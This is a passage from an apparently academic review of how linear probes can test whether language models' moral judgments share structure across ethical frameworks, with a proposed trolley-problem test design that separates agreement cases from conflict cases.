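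Liu and colleagues scored training cases to find the ones a prediction depends on. When Mistral named the moral foundation before writing a rule of thumb, its rules came closer to the reference ones (0.836 against 0.777 on a similarity score). But the ten highest-scoring training cases were mostly no more likely to share the test case's foundation than when Mistral skipped this step. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still generalized by meaning at the level of words. However, the scoring method may simply be poor at finding the relevant cases. In the sentiment task, only about half of the highest-scoring cases shared the test case's sentiment, which is what chance would give with two equally common labels.

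The argument remains plausible, at least for small fine-tuned models and situations that involve a single foundation, which are all the study covers. A transfer test can examine it more directly by scoring the probe on the quarter of target cases that least resemble their nearest source case, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. If the probe still transfers to those cases, similar wording and topic can't fully explain the transfer.

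### From successful transfer to coherence

If a probe trained on one kind of judgment works on another, and the controls are good, then the activations share a direction that tracks the label in both, and the two kinds of judgment draw on common structure. Transfer doesn't show that this structure is moral or that the judgments cohere.

The shared direction could represent the letter the model is about to answer with, or how unpleasant the described events are. Shuffling the answer letters can rule out the first explanation, and including scenarios about bad luck can rule out the second. The direction could also represent general approval, which is harder to rule out because there is good evidence that models use it. In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that most distinctly affected moral answers. They measured each head's effect by copying its output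 between the two versions of a phrase, as in their layer-by-layer test. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral phrases as in phrases about prudence, manners, taste or evidence (a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't).

The same heads matter for the cases that transfer tests use. Removing their output cut the gap between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS items by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. A probe that transfers between two parts of ETHICS could easily be detecting the output of this general mechanism.

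That would be evidence against a specifically moral faculty in models, but not necessarily against coherence. Someone who judges both a theft and a clumsy argument to be "bad" may be using one capacity for evaluation together with separate knowledge of which standard applies. The models seem able to identify which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete "is a matter of", the most probable of five standards matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models also gave more weight to a harm to other people than to the same harm to oneself, and the reverse never occurred. This is modest evidence that the verdicts depend on the standard as well as on general approval.

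Common structure can also make a model's judgments less coherent. Cho and colleagues asked models to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds. Qwen2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence is grammatical. Its ratings of what an object was worth also correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the deed in the same sentence. When the researchers reversed the part of the activations along the moral direction, the correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The large closed models they tested mostly rated grammar independently of morality, though morality still affected the price ratings of some smaller closed models.

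This leakage would count as success on a transfer test, since a moral probe would partly predict the model's price ratings. But the leakage lacks fit, because how moral a deed is gives no reason to change the price of a watch.

### From failed transfer to incoherence

Inferring that judgments are incoherent because a probe fails to transfer can go wrong in more ways than the opposite inference. The labels may record different things in the two datasets, or the scores may have shifted past the cutoff. A linear probe may also miss nonlinear structure, or structure that appears only once the model reasons in writing.

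Even when none of this applies, a failure to transfer may be what we should expect from a coherent pluralist, someone who thinks that several moral considerations matter and that none reduces to the others. If a doctor tells a dying patient a comforting lie, for example, the act is kind but dishonest. A kindness probe that matched the correct honesty label in this case would misclassify the act as unkind.

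Ethical frameworks often agree. For example, poisoning a neighbor's dog is wrong under both duty-based and consequentialist ethics. The two frameworks differ on hard cases, which philosophers often invent to show where they disagree. If a model understands both frameworks, probes should therefore transfer well between them where they agree and diverge in an orderly way where they conflict.

Take a runaway mine cart that is rolling towards five workers, with a bystander and a heavily built stranger beside the track.

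| Case | Judged by duties | Judged by consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A. The bystander shouts a warning, and all five get clear | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B. Nobody is on the track, and the bystander pushes the stranger in front of the cart | Wrong | Wrong |
| C. The bystander pushes the stranger in front of the cart, which kills him and saves the five | Wrong | Acceptable |
| D. The bystander leaves the stranger alone, and the five die | Acceptable | Wrong |

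Suppose a probe has learned the duty verdicts and classifies 90% of each type of case correctly. Scored against the consequence labels, it is 90% accurate on A and B, where the frameworks agree, and 10% accurate on C and D, where they conflict. If the four types are equally common, its overall transfer accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. More generally, if the frameworks conflict on a share q of the target cases, a perfect probe for one framework scores 1 − q on the other. Separate scores for agreement and conflict cases are therefore needed to tell whether a model represents both frameworks or neither.

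Because ETHICS leaves out dilemmas, legitimate disagreement between frameworks can't explain the transfer failures that Xu and colleagues found. But perfect transfer wouldn't have shown that the models could tell the frameworks apart, because a model with a single scale of acceptability would do just as well on easy cases.

### A test set with agreement and conflict

A proper test set would contain a few hundred scenarios, each in four versions like those above, and would cover promises, property and confidences as well as killing. The duty and consequence verdicts would vary independently, as morality and grammar do in the sentences by Cho and colleagues.

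People trained in ethics should rate what each framework implies, without seeing the intended answers. Some scenarios will have to be dropped. For instance, many deontologists would allow a bystander to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but not to push someone in front of it, so the pushing case is the safer choice.

The probe should learn right and wrong from versions A and B only, with no framework named in the prompt. Both frameworks give these versions the same labels, so the training can't teach the probe which framework to follow. The researcher then applies it to new scenarios, with prompts that ask for a verdict either by the person's duties or by the effects on everyone, and that end in the same words. The measure of orderly divergence is

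divergence = (C_effects − C_duties) − (D_effects − D_duties)

where C_effects is the probe's average score for version C when the prompt asks about effects, and so on. Suppose that switching the prompt from duties to effects moves version C from −1.5 to 0.5 and version D from 1.0 to −1.0. The divergence is 2 − (−2) = 4. If the effects prompt instead raised every score by 2, because it made the model more approving in general, the divergence would be 0. A shift that only misplaces the cutoff cancels in the same way.

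Versions A and B should each keep the same verdict under both prompts. Varying the number of people saved also helps. As the number rises from five to fifty to five hundred, the score for pushing should rise when the prompt is about effects and stay roughly flat when it is about duties, at least for a strict duty with no exception for large numbers. A model that had memorized famous trolley problems might handle the five-person case correctly but behave erratically at larger numbers.

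Two precautions from earlier experiments apply here. The first is to include the opposite-day control from the tests of political viewpoints. The second concerns where the probe is read. A probe on the last prompt token can miss much of an ethical instruction's effect, so a divergence of zero means little if the model's written answers change. In that case, it would be worth reading the probe again at the end of the answer.

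No published study has run this test at a useful scale. Shi's ten pairs of opposed questions come closest, and Reblitz-Richardson found suggestive evidence in another kind of conflict. Directions for dilemmas that share a foundation, such as care versus fairness and care versus loyalty, were more similar than directions for dilemmas that share none (a mean cosine of 0.273 compared with 0.196). So the model's representations of moral conflicts have some order, though the probes don't track how the model would resolve them.

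### One moral principle or many

The amount of common structure a coherent judge should have depends partly on whether morality is one thing or several, and psychologists disagree about this for humans. Schein and Gray, in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people condemn an act in proportion to how much it violates a norm, provokes negative feeling and appears harmful. They define harm as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, as perceived by the person judging. An article in The Psychologist describes this as a template that people use to detect harm in many kinds of wrongdoing and to fill it in when it seems absent. On this account, someone who condemns a neighbor for privately cutting up a flag for cleaning rags would see a victim somewhere, perhaps the nation.

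Supporters of Moral Foundations Theory reply that harm matters to only some moral judgments, and that people often cite it to justify a reaction they already had. A critique published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes reducing morality to harm as parsimonious but perhaps too good to be true. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, which takes the harm-based side, lists experiments meant to settle the matter, including tests of whether people really see "harmless" taboos as harmless and whether they process harm and purity differently.

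The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Schein and Gray reject separate mental modules for each foundation but accept that people hold a variety of values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* summarizes research on humans, in which studies often find several moral dimensions that are correlated, and brain imaging shows overlapping activity with distinguishable patterns. Integration in a model would look roughly like this.

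*Tracing Moral Foundations* treats the separable foundation directions in its 14 models as support for pluralism over harm-based accounts, but this doesn't follow. Schein and Gray claim that perceived harm is central to why people condemn both betrayal and desecration, which is compatible with the two being distinguishable. Any capable model would separate them by topic, whichever theory is right. Separability is also weak evidence of how important a distinction is within the model. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The agreement score peaked at 0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

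The angles between foundations don't clearly support the harm-based account either. If harm were the template for all moral judgment, we might expect the care direction, which concerns harm most directly, to lie closest to the others. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B it is the most distant, with an average cosine of 0.23 to the other five, while loyalty and authority average 0.29. These differences are small and the directions are noisy. A harm template could also be the part that all six share, in which case care wouldn't have to be closest to the others.

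A transfer test could address the dispute more directly. Researchers could train a probe to separate acts of deliberately hurting someone from similar acts in which nobody gets hurt, then apply it to private taboos with no obvious victim, each paired with an ordinary private act. Transfer would support a harm template in the model, provided that the probe does not respond the same way to accidents that have a victim but no intentional agent, such as a falling branch injuring a hiker.

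Emotional tone is hard to control for because negative feeling is one of Schein and Gray's three elements of condemnation. Removing everything emotional from a moral direction could therefore remove part of the judgment. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, separate gut feelings from appraisals of the act, such as how disgusting it is. A language model has no body to produce gut feelings, but it may well represent appraisals. Testing the probe on unpleasant events that violate no norm therefore seems better than subtracting a general direction for unpleasantness.

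None of this would show who is right about humans. A model learns from what people write, including any talk of harm they add after they have made a judgment, so it could learn a harm template from human rhetoric even if human moral judgment doesn't use one.

### What each pattern of results permits

| Pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The probe transfers, but also separates good from bad in non-moral cases | The model has a general evaluation direction. Whether its moral judgments fit together is open |
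| It transfers only to cases that resemble the source | The model may generalize by resemblance |
| It transfers to dissimilar easy cases and passes the controls | The judgments share structure where the frameworks agree. The model may or may not distinguish the frameworks |
| It also diverges in an orderly way on conflict cases | The best available support for coherence, and for a model that can apply more than one framework |
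| It transfers on easy cases, but neither its scores nor the model's answers change with the framework on conflict cases | The model probably applies one standard throughout. It may be coherent, but it doesn't show pluralism |
| Accuracy is low but AUROC is high | The cutoff has moved. This is no evidence of incoherence |
| Transfer fails and the labels mean different things | No conclusion about the model |
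| Transfer fails on easy cases with matching labels, while a probe trained on the target works | The two kinds of judgment probably use different linear directions at that point in the model. This is the best evidence for case-by-case knowledge, though the judgments may still connect elsewhere |
| The target's own probe fails too | The test can't show whether the judgments are related |
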